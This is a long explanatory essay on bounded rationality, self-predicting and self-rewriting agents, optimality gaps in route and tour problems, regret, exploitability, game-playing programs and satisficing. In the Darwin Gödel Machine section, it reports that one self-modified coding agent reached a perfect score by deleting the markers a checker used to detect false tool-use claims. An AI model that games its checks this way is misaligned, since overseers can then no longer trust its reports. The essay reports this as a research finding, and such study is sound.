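Sometimes an agent's choice changes which option is better. Suppose a delivery firm's vans all use the same route planner, which must choose between a bridge and a detour. The detour takes 120 minutes. The bridge takes 100 minutes for a single van, but 160 if the planner sends all the vans that way, because there are enough of them to jam it. Whichever road the planner chooses, each van would have been quicker on the other. So no planner can predict both times correctly and always send the vans by the quicker road.

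*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies a simpler problem of this kind. One option always pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 if it doesn't. Whichever option the agent takes, the other pays more, so no agent can know what both options will pay and always take the better one.

Regret is a poor standard here because an agent can have less regret while earning less. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always takes the sure 1/2 earns 50. The other option would have paid 1 each time, or 100 in total, so the agent's regret is 50. An agent that alternates between the options earns 25. Given its record of choices, either option would have paid 50 if taken in every round, so its regret is 25.

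The standard that Oesterheld and colleagues propose makes no use of what an untaken option would have paid. In every round the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it gets.
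- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent can take either a sure amount, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, or a distant binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis recommends the sure amount and promises exactly that amount. The reward always matches, so the agent can't go on estimating less. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49, which is slightly below the digits' average of 0.5. A third promises 0.9 from the digits. After 100 tests, the total reward is about 40 less than it promised, which gives the agent a good reason to ignore it.

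The agent's estimates therefore have to rise to about 0.5 when the sure amount is 0.3, and 0.6 when it is 0.6. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, it must earn about 0.55 a round. If it can't predict the digits, it must take the digit when the sure amount is 0.3 and the sure amount when it is 0.6. The same conditions lead an agent to take the sure 1/2 almost every time in the problem where the other option depends on its choice. By similar reasoning, the route planner should settle on the detour.

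Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. The hypothesis with the highest bid decides what the agent does, pays what it promised and keeps the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, but each receives a small allowance, so even one with a bad record eventually gets another chance. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. In the first million rounds, the first hypothesis receives about 14.4, enough for about 36 tests if it loses 0.4 in each. The tenth would need more than 10⁴³ rounds to receive a total of 1. A designer could choose a more generous schedule, but the list of hypotheses is endless, so some good ones will always be far down the list.

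"Rational" here means that the agent's estimates hold up, and that every method it keeps rejecting has a growing record of delivering less than it predicted. Nobody has to know which action or method is best. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, whereas a bounded-optimal program is generally hard to find. But the theory guarantees nothing about any particular decision. Oesterheld and colleagues say no theory could specify how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing on whatever problem we had.

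The theory can also allow many outcomes when two such agents interact. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they may learn to cooperate, even though each cares only about the current round. They may also settle into other patterns of play, as long as each gets at least as much as it could guarantee for itself.

### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI finds its next action by searching through every possible plan. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent, Self-AIXI, that searches only one action ahead. It uses its past actions to predict how it will behave later, then takes the action that would bring the most reward if the prediction were right. Like an actualist advising Professor Procrastinate, it treats its own later conduct as something to predict.

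Suppose going left earns 3 today and could earn 10 tomorrow, but Self-AIXI predicts that it would choose badly tomorrow and earn only 4. Going right earns 5 today and 4 tomorrow. Self-AIXI goes right because it expects a total of 9 from going right and 7 from going left, although going left and then choosing well would earn 13. But each time it picks the action it expects to earn the most, it gains evidence that it chooses well. Once it expects to choose well after going left, it will go left.

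Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's performance and AIXI's shrinks to zero, given two main assumptions. One is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers when predicting itself. They didn't show which useful sets of policies satisfy this assumption, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can hold.

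The second assumption is that the agent's prospects are not much worse after the actions it avoids than after those it takes. If each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, the agent's average shortfall can be at most about 11% larger after the worst action. This might fail in the example if the agent never went left and never learned how well it would do there. Catt and colleagues only conjecture that the assumption holds, except in some exotic cases.

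They also tested computable approximations of both agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in two, which is encouraging but is only weak evidence of how the agents would compare on harder problems.

Self-AIXI still keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the world. In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues combined the two models. Their agents assign probabilities to "universes" that contain both the agent and its surroundings, so an agent's own actions can be evidence about everything else, including what similar agents will do.

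This matters when an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a near copy. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim 0. If the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that its opponent will make the same choice, cooperating has an expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and betraying 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. It therefore cooperates, as it would at any chance above 5/7, or about 71%.

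A causal decision theorist would betray the copy, because the agent's choice doesn't affect what the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that this treats the choice as an intervention from outside the universe, when it is part of how the universe unfolds. That is a good reason to use the correlation between the two choices when making predictions, but it may not settle the dispute, because a causal theorist can accept the correlation and still deny that it is a reason to cooperate.

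Their main results also need strong assumptions, including that an agent gives some probability to the true universe and the agents in it. This is difficult because adding one agent's policy to another's list of possibilities can change what the second agent should do, which can change what the first should do, and so on. One solution is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle, and answers at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. All the agents have to share the oracle, and no computer can run the resulting agents exactly. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to break the assumption about the true universe, and don't know how much would then go wrong.

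The agents must also give every action a nonzero probability, which prevents the 0/0 problem. But agents with the sort of dogmatic prior that stops AIXI from exploring can still fall into something like the five-and-ten trap. They may treat any departure from their usual policy as strong evidence that they live in a universe with terrible rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic policy, beliefs of this kind can keep an agent following it.

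### Agents that rewrite themselves

An agent made of ordinary parts can change those parts. Before it replaces itself with a cleverer version, it needs some reason to trust that version, but it can't predict everything the new version will do, or it would already be as clever. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to planning a drive through an unfamiliar city, where you choose the route in advance and trust your later self with the details.

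Löb's theorem makes such trust hard to justify by proof. An agent might reason that its successor will act only on what the successor can prove, and that whatever the successor can prove is true. If both use the same proof system, and the agent can prove the second claim for every statement, then by Löb's theorem the agent can prove every statement, including false ones. An agent that trusts its later self for no reason can put off a task forever on the grounds that it will do it later.

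In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a self-improving program that can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs. Before making a change, it must prove that doing so now has a higher expected utility than continuing to run its present code, which would keep searching for other changes. Schmidhuber therefore calls each change globally optimal. The guarantee depends on the machine's assumptions about its hardware and environment being correct, and the machine can't make an improvement unless it can prove the benefit.

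Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, and use tests instead. Their system starts with a coding agent built around a language model. The agent edits its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. Versions that still work go into an archive, from which the system picks the next ones to modify. The archive includes more than the best version so far because a mediocre version may lead to better ones.

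The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from better tools and ways of working. A successor from later in 2025, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses which version to modify based on how well that version's descendants have done. Its developers report better results with less computing time.

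A test can show that one program is better than another because the system can run both on the same tasks. On 200 tasks, a rise from 20% to 50% would mean 100 successes instead of 40, which is very unlikely to be luck. To show that a program was the best possible, the system would have to show that no program yet to be written could be better, and no sample of tasks can show that.

Even the claim that a new version is "better than before" needs care when many versions are compared, because the top scorer may have been lucky. Suppose 80 versions each had a 50% chance of solving any task. If each attempted 200 tasks, with independent results, the top scorer would typically solve about 59%. Demski and Garrabrant describe the general problem that picking whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure predictably leads to disappointment. Testing the winner on new tasks would correct for the luck.

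New tasks won't help if the agent has found a way to cheat. Zhang and colleagues tried to get their system to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have used its tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect false claims.

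## Measuring how far an action falls short of the best

An agent can sometimes show that its action is close to the best without knowing which action is best. Suppose the courier has planned a route of 105 km, and a mathematician proves that no route through the same stops is shorter than 100 km. The courier's route is then at most 5 km, or 5%, longer than the shortest route. The excess may be smaller, because the shortest route could have any length from 100 to 105 km. The optimality gap is the difference between what an agent achieved and a proven limit on what any option could achieve.

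The proof puts an upper limit on the courier's shortfall, and finding a better route puts a lower limit on it. If a colleague finds a route of 103 km, the courier's route is at least 2 km longer than the best one. The colleague needs only one example, but the proof has to cover every possible route.

### Dropping some of the rules

Mathematicians usually prove such limits by relaxing the problem, which means dropping some of its rules. Every real route satisfies the remaining rules, so the shortest solution to the relaxed problem can't be longer than the shortest real route.

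Suppose a courier must make a round trip through six stops, three in each of two villages. Stops in the same village are 1 km apart, and stops in different villages are 10 km apart. A round trip uses two roads at each stop, one to arrive by and one to leave by. If we keep only that rule, the shortest solution is a separate loop around each village, with a total length of 6 km. Neither loop reaches all six stops, but every real route also follows the rule, so it must be at least 6 km long. We can then add the rule that at least two roads must connect the villages, since the courier has to go across and come back. Every solution uses six roads, so the minimum length is now 2 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 24 km. A real route of 24 km exists, so it must be the shortest.

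For large maps, programs also allow fractions of roads, which makes the relaxed problem much easier to solve. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes the mathematician William Cook explaining that the method can send half a salesman along each branch of a fork. The program then adds more rules that every real route satisfies, which raises the limit towards the length of the best known route.

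If the limit stops rising, the program can split the problem into cases. Suppose the best known route is 105 km, every route that uses the bridge is at least 106 km, and every route that avoids it is at least 102 km. The program can discard every route that uses the bridge, and the gap shrinks from 5 km to 3 km. A shorter known route lets it discard more cases, so the University of Waterloo researchers start with a very good one.

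### Bars, towns and stars

The tour of South Korean bars has no gap. Cook and his colleagues ran the computation from December 2024 to March 2025 and proved that no other order of the 81,998 stops would shorten the 178-day walk by even a second. The number of possible tours is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. This is the largest road-map problem anyone has solved with a proof. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes a larger problem, from chip design, that researchers solved in 2005–06.

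The proof relies on about 3.4 billion estimated walking times. A different tour could still be quicker to walk in practice, because the estimates don't include every red light.

For larger problems, researchers have very good tours and very small gaps. The table combines results from the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, which covers towns and villages all over the world, and from Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, in *3D Star TSPs*, who plan tours through space. (TSP stands for "travelling salesman problem", the usual name for the courier's problem.)

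| Stops | Number of stops | Most the tour can exceed the shortest |
|---|---|---|
| Bars in South Korea | 81,998 | 0 |
| Stars | 250,000 | 0.00043% |
| Towns and villages | 1,904,711 | 0.0471% |
| Stars | 2,079,471 | 0.00074% |
| Stars | 100,000,000 | 0.076% |
| Stars | 1,331,906,450 | 0.38% |

The gap between a tour's length and the proven lower limit can be due to a poor tour or a poor limit. The world tour is about 7.5 million km long, with a gap of about 3,538 km. Yuichi Nagata shortened the tour by 44 metres in October 2025, and all the improvements since October 2011 total only about 22 km. These small improvements, and a limit that dates from June 2007, suggest that the tour is already very close to the shortest and that a better limit would close most of the gap, but they don't rule out a much shorter tour that nobody has found.

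Applegate, Cook and Helsgaun, in *1,331,906,450 Stars*, likewise attribute most of their gap to the limit, and hope to improve it with new software. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that newer methods have produced limits for relaxed problems with up to 12 billion non-zero entries. The relaxation can also be weak. Mathematicians have built maps on which the standard version gives a limit well below the length of the shortest tour, and *The Integrality Gap of the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2025) discusses how far below it can fall. The usual conjecture is that the shortest tour is never more than 4/3 as long as the limit.

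A rough comparison can mislead far more than a weak limit. The tour of the stars found by Applegate and colleagues is at most 0.38% longer than the shortest possible tour. But they mention a NASA figure of over four light-years for the average distance between stars. The steps in their tour are about three times that, so someone comparing the two might think the tour is three times as long as necessary.

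### Regret against a chosen rival

The courier's map gives all the distances in advance. When an agent has to learn as it goes, researchers often measure its regret, which is the value it loses compared with the best policy in a stated comparison class. Over a series of rounds t,

Regret = max_π Σ_t V_t(π) – Σ_t V_t(agent)

Here π can be any policy in the comparison class, and V_t(π) is the value that π would have earned in round t.

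Suppose that over 100 days the bridge takes 100 minutes on 75 days and 160 minutes on the other 25, while the detour always takes 120. Always using the bridge would have taken 11,500 minutes, and always using the detour 12,000. A courier who drove for 11,800 minutes has a regret of 300 minutes against the better of these two policies, or three minutes a day. If we add the policy of checking a reliable traffic report before choosing a road, which would have taken 10,500 minutes, the regret rises to 1,300 minutes, even though the courier's driving is the same.

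An agent can guarantee low regret without knowing which policy will turn out best. A method called Hedge picks a policy at random each day and gives less weight to policies that have lost more so far. If each day's loss is between 0 and 1, and the agent knows how many days T it will run, the method's expected regret against N policies is at most

√(T × ln N / 2)

Travel times on the courier's two roads span 60 minutes, so we multiply the limit by 60. This gives about 353 minutes over 100 days and 3,532 minutes over 10,000 days, or about 3.5 minutes a day falling to 0.35. The guarantee holds for any traffic pattern that doesn't respond to the courier's choices, as long as the courier learns each evening how long both roads took. It doesn't extend to agents that can fall into traps, like the agent that had to choose permanently between two doors.

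### Competing with hindsight

A competitive ratio compares the agent with someone who knew what was going to happen. A rule has a competitive ratio of c if, for every possible sequence of events σ,

Cost(rule, σ) ≤ c × Cost(best choice with hindsight, σ)

Suppose the courier can rent a van for £50 a day or buy one for £500, and doesn't know how long the work will last. One rule is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. If the work ends within nine days, the courier has paid the minimum. If it lasts longer, the courier pays 9 × £50 + £500 = £950, while someone with hindsight would have paid £500. The rule therefore has a competitive ratio of 1.9. A courier who bought a van immediately might pay ten times the minimum, because the work could end after a day. If the courier always rented, there would be no limit to how many times the minimum they could pay, because the work could go on indefinitely.

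No other fixed day for buying the van guarantees a lower ratio, but a courier with a year's contract should still buy it immediately. Minimizing the competitive ratio protects against the worst case, however unlikely that case is. The ratio also needs a scale with a natural zero, such as money, because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary.

### Exploitability

Someone playing a game may face an opponent who looks for weaknesses. Exploitability measures how much a strategy can lose to the opponent best suited to beat it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss,

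Exploitability(s) = v – min_o u(s, o)

The first term, v, is the highest average result any strategy can guarantee, and u(s, o) is the average result of strategy s against opponent o.

In rock, paper, scissors, v is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always chooses paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the player loses 0.25 a game on average and has an exploitability of 0.25. A player who chooses all three equally often has an exploitability of zero, but only breaks even against someone who always chooses rock, when always choosing paper would win every game. So the least exploitable strategy, which is the best one against a perfect opponent, may be far from the best against the actual opponent.

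In larger games, nobody can check every opponent, so researchers train an opponent to beat a particular agent, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes. If the trained opponent wins often, the agent is at least that exploitable, but a better opponent might still succeed where this one fails.

### Games with a known maximum

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but they didn't have to examine them all. They worked backwards to find the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, and searched forwards from the start until they reached positions whose results they knew. To prove that one side could avoid losing, they needed only one good reply to each of the other side's moves. No superintelligence could beat a program that follows this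 proof from the normal starting position.

In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues came very close to solving heads-up limit hold'em, a form of poker with two players and fixed bet sizes. Their strategy's exploitability, the average amount it would lose to a perfect counter-strategy, was about 0.001 big blinds a hand (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Someone who used that counter-strategy for 12 hours a day over 70 years, playing 200 hands an hour, still couldn't be 95% confident that their winnings weren't just luck. A perfect strategy can therefore guarantee at most about 0.001 big blinds a hand more than this one, and we can know this without knowing the perfect strategy.

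Chess and Go are too complicated to solve from the starting position. Researchers at the University of Alberta (2024) say we can't, in general, estimate how close the best programs are to perfect play. *Diversifying AI* (2023) points out that the top chess programs were still getting stronger each season, so the earlier ones can't have been perfect.

### Counting a superhuman program's mistakes

Chess positions with up to seven pieces are an exception, because endgame tables give their exact results. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used such tables to study people's mistakes in recorded games. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) used them to test Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, on positions from nine types of endgame. A move counted as a mistake if it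 turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only made a win slower.

With three pieces on the board and 400 simulations per move, the program made no mistakes in 54,031 positions. With four pieces, it made 714 mistakes in about 20.6 million positions, or one in 29,000. Without search, the same network made 47,581 mistakes in the four-piece positions. More search usually helped, but in one position, until it had run about 12,000 simulations, the program chose a move that only drew.

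This test is several years old, and a program in a tournament would normally search far more. But four-piece endgames are among the simplest positions in chess. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) mentions five-piece endgames that were far too hard for the strongest network available to earlier researchers, even with deep search.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared two leading chess programs on positions with three to five pieces. Without search and with their ratings limited to 2850, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and Leela in 1.32%. When White had a queen and rook against a single pawn, 87% of Stockfish's mistakes came in positions where White was attacking the pawn, which a person would usually just take. These figures don't measure either program at full strength, but they show that a program can make mistakes in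 positions a person would find easy.

Husna and Müller did a similar test on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They used endgame puzzles that split into small, separate battles, which an exact solver can handle. On 22 difficult puzzles, KataGo found a winning move 58% of the time without search and 74% of the time with a small search. On 126 mostly easier positions, the small search found a winning move 98% of the time. In matches against the solver from those easier positions, with a somewhat larger search, KataGo held on to the win in 90.8% of games. Small error rates per move can add up over a game. A program with a 2% chance of throwing away the win on each move has about a 10% chance of doing so within five moves.

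As KataGo searched more, its success rate on the puzzles rose at first and then began to fall. In one puzzle with a single winning move, it kept choosing losing moves even after examining more than 200,000 positions.

Husna and Müller also describe what happened when researchers solved awari, a board game in which players move seeds between pits. The solution showed that the two top programs had played a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time, though people had assumed they were almost perfect.

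### Beating a champion by playing badly

An opponent can also expose a program's mistakes in games that nobody has solved. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, though amateurs easily beat these programs. The programs get KataGo to build a ring of stones and then capture the ring, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. Howard-Snyder's novice couldn't find the moves to beat Karpov, but human experts can learn to use this trick without a computer.

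The result puts a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability. Draws are rare in Go, so a perfect player who played each colour equally often would win at least about half its games. KataGo won fewer than 3% against this opponent, so it fell at least 47 percentage points short. Its games against strong human players alone would not have revealed this shortfall.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix the problem:

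- KataGo's developer had added positions with rings to its training. The new version resisted the original attack, but a fresh opponent beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games with a new trick, after training with 6% as much computation as KataGo. Another opponent used a larger ring to beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and its attackers against each other for nine rounds. The final version usually beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker then won 81% of games against it at a moderate search setting, using less than 5% as much training computation.
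- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design that processes images differently. The new program played at a professional level and still lost to attacks with rings.

None of the three defences had withstood newly trained opponents when Tseng and colleagues published the final version of their work in April 2025. They suspect that self-play training is part of the cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter some kinds of position. The defences did increase the computation needed for some attacks, so Tseng and colleagues also measure how much computation it takes to train a successful attacker. This measure is useful when nobody can calculate exploitability exactly.

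### Counting bits

Some measures of performance make no reference to the best option. In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed measuring "optimisation power" by ranking all possible outcomes according to the agent's preferences. If p is the share of outcomes at least as good as the one the agent got, then

Optimisation power = –log₂ p

A result in the best 1/1,024 of outcomes counts as 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each extra bit halves the share.

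This measure uses only the utility function's ranking of outcomes, so the scale's zero point and the spacing between outcomes don't matter. But someone has to decide which outcomes are possible and how much each one counts. The shortest of the courier's 1.2 billion billion round trips scores about 60 bits. If we also counted trips that missed some of the stops, the same route would score higher.

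A score of 40 bits is impressive, since a courier who picked routes at random would need about a trillion tries on average to match it. Yet about 1.1 million of the possible routes would be at least as good. The score also doesn't measure how much time the best of those routes would save, which could be an hour or a few seconds. Bits can also come from luck, since someone who wins a one-in-16-million lottery with a single ticket scores about 24 bits.

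### Moves that nobody can improve

Yudkowsky also calls an agent "efficient" relative to an observer if the observer can't predict any particular way it will choose badly. Roughly, this means the observer can't name a better move, just as a club player watching Stockfish usually can't.

Efficiency depends on the observer. The awari champions may have been efficient relative to everyone who watched them, yet they chose a wrong move more than one time in ten. Most people would struggle to spot Leela's 714 mistakes without the endgame tables, which make them obvious. KataGo is efficient relative to amateurs in most positions, but an amateur who has learned the trick can recognize that a ring of stones needs saving when KataGo fails to detect it.

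An observer can sometimes detect an error without being able to correct it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested whether Leela Chess Zero gave a position and its mirror image the same evaluation, as it should. The scale runs from –1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If the program gave one position 0.5 and its mirror image –0.1, at least one of the evaluations would be wrong by 0.3 or more, whatever the correct value was. But a program that gave every position 0 would pass this test, so passing is weak evidence of good play.

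### A maximum chosen by the examiners

A test has a known maximum score, but the people who write the test decide what that maximum means. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. That is 2.4 percentage points below the maximum. The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%.

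That maximum is the score for solving 43 particular problems. If the examiners added 57 problems that Astra couldn't solve, its score would fall to about 42%, although its mathematical ability would be the same. Two systems could also both score 100% even if one took a minute per problem and the other took a week, or if only one of them could solve harder problems.

When a test contains mistakes, the best possible answers may not get the highest score. If five of the 50 answers in an answer key are wrong, a mathematician who solves every problem correctly scores 90%, and a system can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key. In June 2026, Epoch AI updated its FrontierMath benchmark to address errors in 42% of the problems.

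### When nobody knows the limit

Nobody knows the best action for a government or a machine that can do almost anything, so there is nothing to compare its choices with. Before mathematicians can relax a problem, which means loosening its rules to find a limit on the best result, someone has to state those rules and say how to value every result. Nobody has done that for running a country or curing a disease, and an option nobody has thought of may exceed any limit they propose.

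Physics sometimes limits what any possible design can achieve. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases waste heat at 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300/600 = 50% of the heat into work. An engineer whose engine manages 40% therefore knows that no other engine working between those temperatures can beat it by more than ten percentage points. But the engineer doesn't know whether the owner would have done more good by spending the engine's budget on insulation.

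For most actions, the limits we can prove on the shortfall are too loose to be useful. Suppose 10,000 people a year would die of a disease, and a health programme saves 2,000 of them. No programme could save more than 10,000, so this one falls short of the best by at most 8,000 lives. To lower that figure, someone would have to show that no drug, vaccine or change of habits could save some of the others on the same budget. A superintelligence with a complete understanding of the disease might manage this, but finding a better programme would probably be easier. If another programme saved 2,500 people for the same money, we would know the first fell short by at least 500. If a superintelligence found one that saved 9,000, we would know the shortfall was at least 7,000.

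## When an action is not worth doing

Whether an action is worth doing depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a lifeboat crew can sail north and save 10 people, sail south and save 12, or stay in harbour and save nobody. Sailing north saves 10 more people than staying in harbour but 2 fewer than sailing south.

### Why good and bad acts need a baseline

Consequentialists can easily rank the three options: south, north, harbour. But in 1997 the philosopher Alastair Norcross argued that they have no principled way to call sailing north a good act or a bad one. They can't define a good act as one that leaves the world better than it was before, because a doctor who slows an incurable disease may leave the patient sicker than before the treatment, and the treatment can still be good.

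They might instead compare the act with doing nothing. Norcross imagines ten people who will all die unless someone presses one of ten buttons. The first button saves one person, the second saves two, and so on up to the tenth, which saves everyone. Pressing the first button is better than doing nothing, so on this proposal it is a good act, even though saving all ten would have been just as easy.

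A third proposal is to compare the action with what the agent would otherwise have done. The voyage north is then a gain of 10 if the captain is lazy and would have stayed in harbour, but a loss of 2 if he is conscientious and would have gone south. This means the lazy captain's act counts as good because he is lazy.

Norcross concludes that consequentialists should say only how much better or worse an act is than particular alternatives. This is called the scalar view. He and Howard-Snyder had argued in 1993 that consequentialists should give up the idea of a right act. If people had a duty to give 10% of their income to charity, going from 9% to 10% would seem to matter in a way that going from 8% to 9% didn't, although both steps might do the same amount of good.

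Critics reply that morality requires some actions, and a ranking alone doesn't require the captain to go anywhere. Norcross answers that the ranking gives the captain reasons. Saving two more lives is a reason to go south, and saving 200 more would be a stronger one. Whether to blame the captain for going north is a separate question, which a consequentialist can settle by asking what blame would achieve.

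Norcross also lets people keep using words like "good", because the conversation can supply a baseline. Families who feared that no boat would sail can truthfully call the voyage north good, and an inspector comparing the two routes can truthfully call it bad. In 2018 Neil Sinhababu defended a version of the scalar view in which rightness itself comes in degrees. These replies explain how people can talk about good acts but don't pick out one baseline for every purpose.

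Researchers can simply stipulate a baseline. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) measures an action's impact against wasting the same time or money, and splits the impact into two parts:

Impact of x = (P_x – P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x – K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, and b is the baseline. One of the essay's examples is a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but make the future 5% less valuable. If K is 100 without that government, the lower risk adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the less valuable future subtracts 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the impact is –4.

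Changing the baseline adds the same amount to every action's impact, so the ranking stays the same, but the sign of an action's impact can change. If the government were going to form anyway, preventing it would be a gain of 4.

### The case for good enough

One could draw a fixed line between acceptable and unacceptable actions somewhere below the best action. Michael Slote, the leading defender of this idea, describes a person who wants to be a really fine lawyer but has no wish to be the best lawyer she can be, and a house-seller who takes a satisfactory offer immediately, even though they could wait a few days for a higher one without losing or risking anything. Slote thinks both can be rational, and that people who always try to get the most out of a situation suffer anxieties that others avoid.

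In *Rationality within Reason*, Schmidtz (1992) accepts the point about anxiety but uses it to defend satisficing only as a way of searching. People have many goals, and time spent on one is time not spent on the others. Someone who wants life as a whole to go as well as possible will therefore settle for a toothpaste that is good enough. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that he had listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first one with at least 85% of them. The first house he saw had 85%, so he bought it.

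Philip Pettit also discussed taking the first option above a threshold, but he criticizes Slote's stronger view. He holds that whatever makes one option better than another is a reason to choose it. He and Geoffrey Brennan pointed out that someone who wants the most good might do best by making a habit of aiming only for enough.

These defences treat satisficing as a way to maximise something else. In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum argues that satisficing would be rational even for an agent with unlimited time and computing power. Suppose a woman wants to run a marathon and also loves to sing, but can't train and sing at once. Singing for one more second makes no noticeable difference to her training, so at each moment she prefers to go on singing. If she always acts on that preference, she never trains and misses a marathon that mattered more to her than any amount of singing.

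Tenenbaum thinks her mistake was in the whole pattern of her actions, and that she may have made no mistake at any particular second. Her goals are vague because nothing determines exactly how much training or singing she needs, so he thinks she has no maximum to aim at. She succeeds if she does enough of both.

A maximiser can reply that each second of training does make a tiny difference. Suppose 300 hours of training, or 1.08 million seconds, would raise her chance of finishing from 0 to 90%. Each second then adds, on average, about one chance in 1.2 million. If finishing is worth more to her than 1.2 million seconds of singing, an average second of training is worth more than a second of singing.

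This reply assumes that she has an exchange rate between marathons and songs. A decision theorist could construct one by asking her to choose between many imaginary gambles, but Tenenbaum doubts that her answers would reflect anything important about her. His argument is therefore stronger for people, whose goals are often vague, than for a machine whose designer has given it a precise utility function.

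### The seller who refuses free money

Satisficing looks much less reasonable when the better option is already available. Suppose Slote's seller receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time and prefers the larger one. Schmidtz argues that the seller can't justify taking $200,000 by calling it satisfactory, because $210,000 is satisfactory too. Tenenbaum agrees about a similar pair of offers, and thinks it is equally hard to defend choosing the worse of two ice creams with the same price and calories. Thorstad likewise objected that lowering the standard of rationality lets people turn down free gains.

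Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, thinks the two sides have partly been arguing about different things. A seller who wants as much money as possible might still take the lower offer because she promised the house to that buyer. Tucker calls this "motivated submaximization". Other reasons for it include loyalty to family, respect for someone's rights, a conflict between values that can't be compared, and the lack of any best option. A satisficer in Tucker's sense has no such reason, and knowingly takes the lower offer because she only wanted enough money.

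By this test, most well-known defenders of satisficing have defended something else. Slote's moderate person turns down a snack because he doesn't need it, and Slote treats that lack of need as a reason not to eat it.

To isolate real satisficing, Tucker imagines choosing between a life with 9 million units of well-being and one with 9 million and one, when nothing else is at stake. Critics argue that the extra unit is a reason to choose the better life, and that it is wrong to go against a reason without an opposing one. Tucker accepts that the extra unit is a reason but denies that every reason creates a requirement. In his view, people are required to take improvements they need to be well off. Beyond that point, an improvement justifies choosing the better option without making it wrong to choose the other.

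Ben Bradley objects that the satisficer has no reason to reject the best. Tucker answers that 9 million units of well-being are a very good reason to choose the life that contains them. He also denies that the choice is incoherent, because if the person's ultimate aim is to have at least 9 million units, either life achieves it. This makes satisficing consistent, but Tucker admits that he has no positive argument for it, so he gives people who feel that an extra unit always matters no reason to change their minds.

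The problem is more serious when other people bear the loss. Bradley argued in 2006 that every version of satisficing consequentialism he could formulate permits people to deliberately prevent better results. Suppose saving 10 people is good enough. One boat is about to save 12, and a bystander disables it so that a smaller boat goes instead and saves 10. The rule permits the sabotage because the result is still good enough.

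Some defenders would allow people to fall short of the best only when doing better would require a personal sacrifice. Bradley argues that this doesn't solve the problem, because a saboteur might have been paid to disable the boat and would have to give up the money to leave it alone. Defenders could add a rule against interfering with rescues, but that rule would forbid the sabotage for a reason other than the number of people saved.

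The threshold also needs a justification. If the threshold is 10 people saved, saving 11 instead of 12 is acceptable but saving 9 instead of 10 is wrong, although one more person dies in each case. Tucker sets the threshold at the point where a person flourishes, which makes more sense for someone's own life than for a rescue. Schmidtz knows of no precise way to define "good enough" and notes that people tend to raise their standards as their expectations rise.

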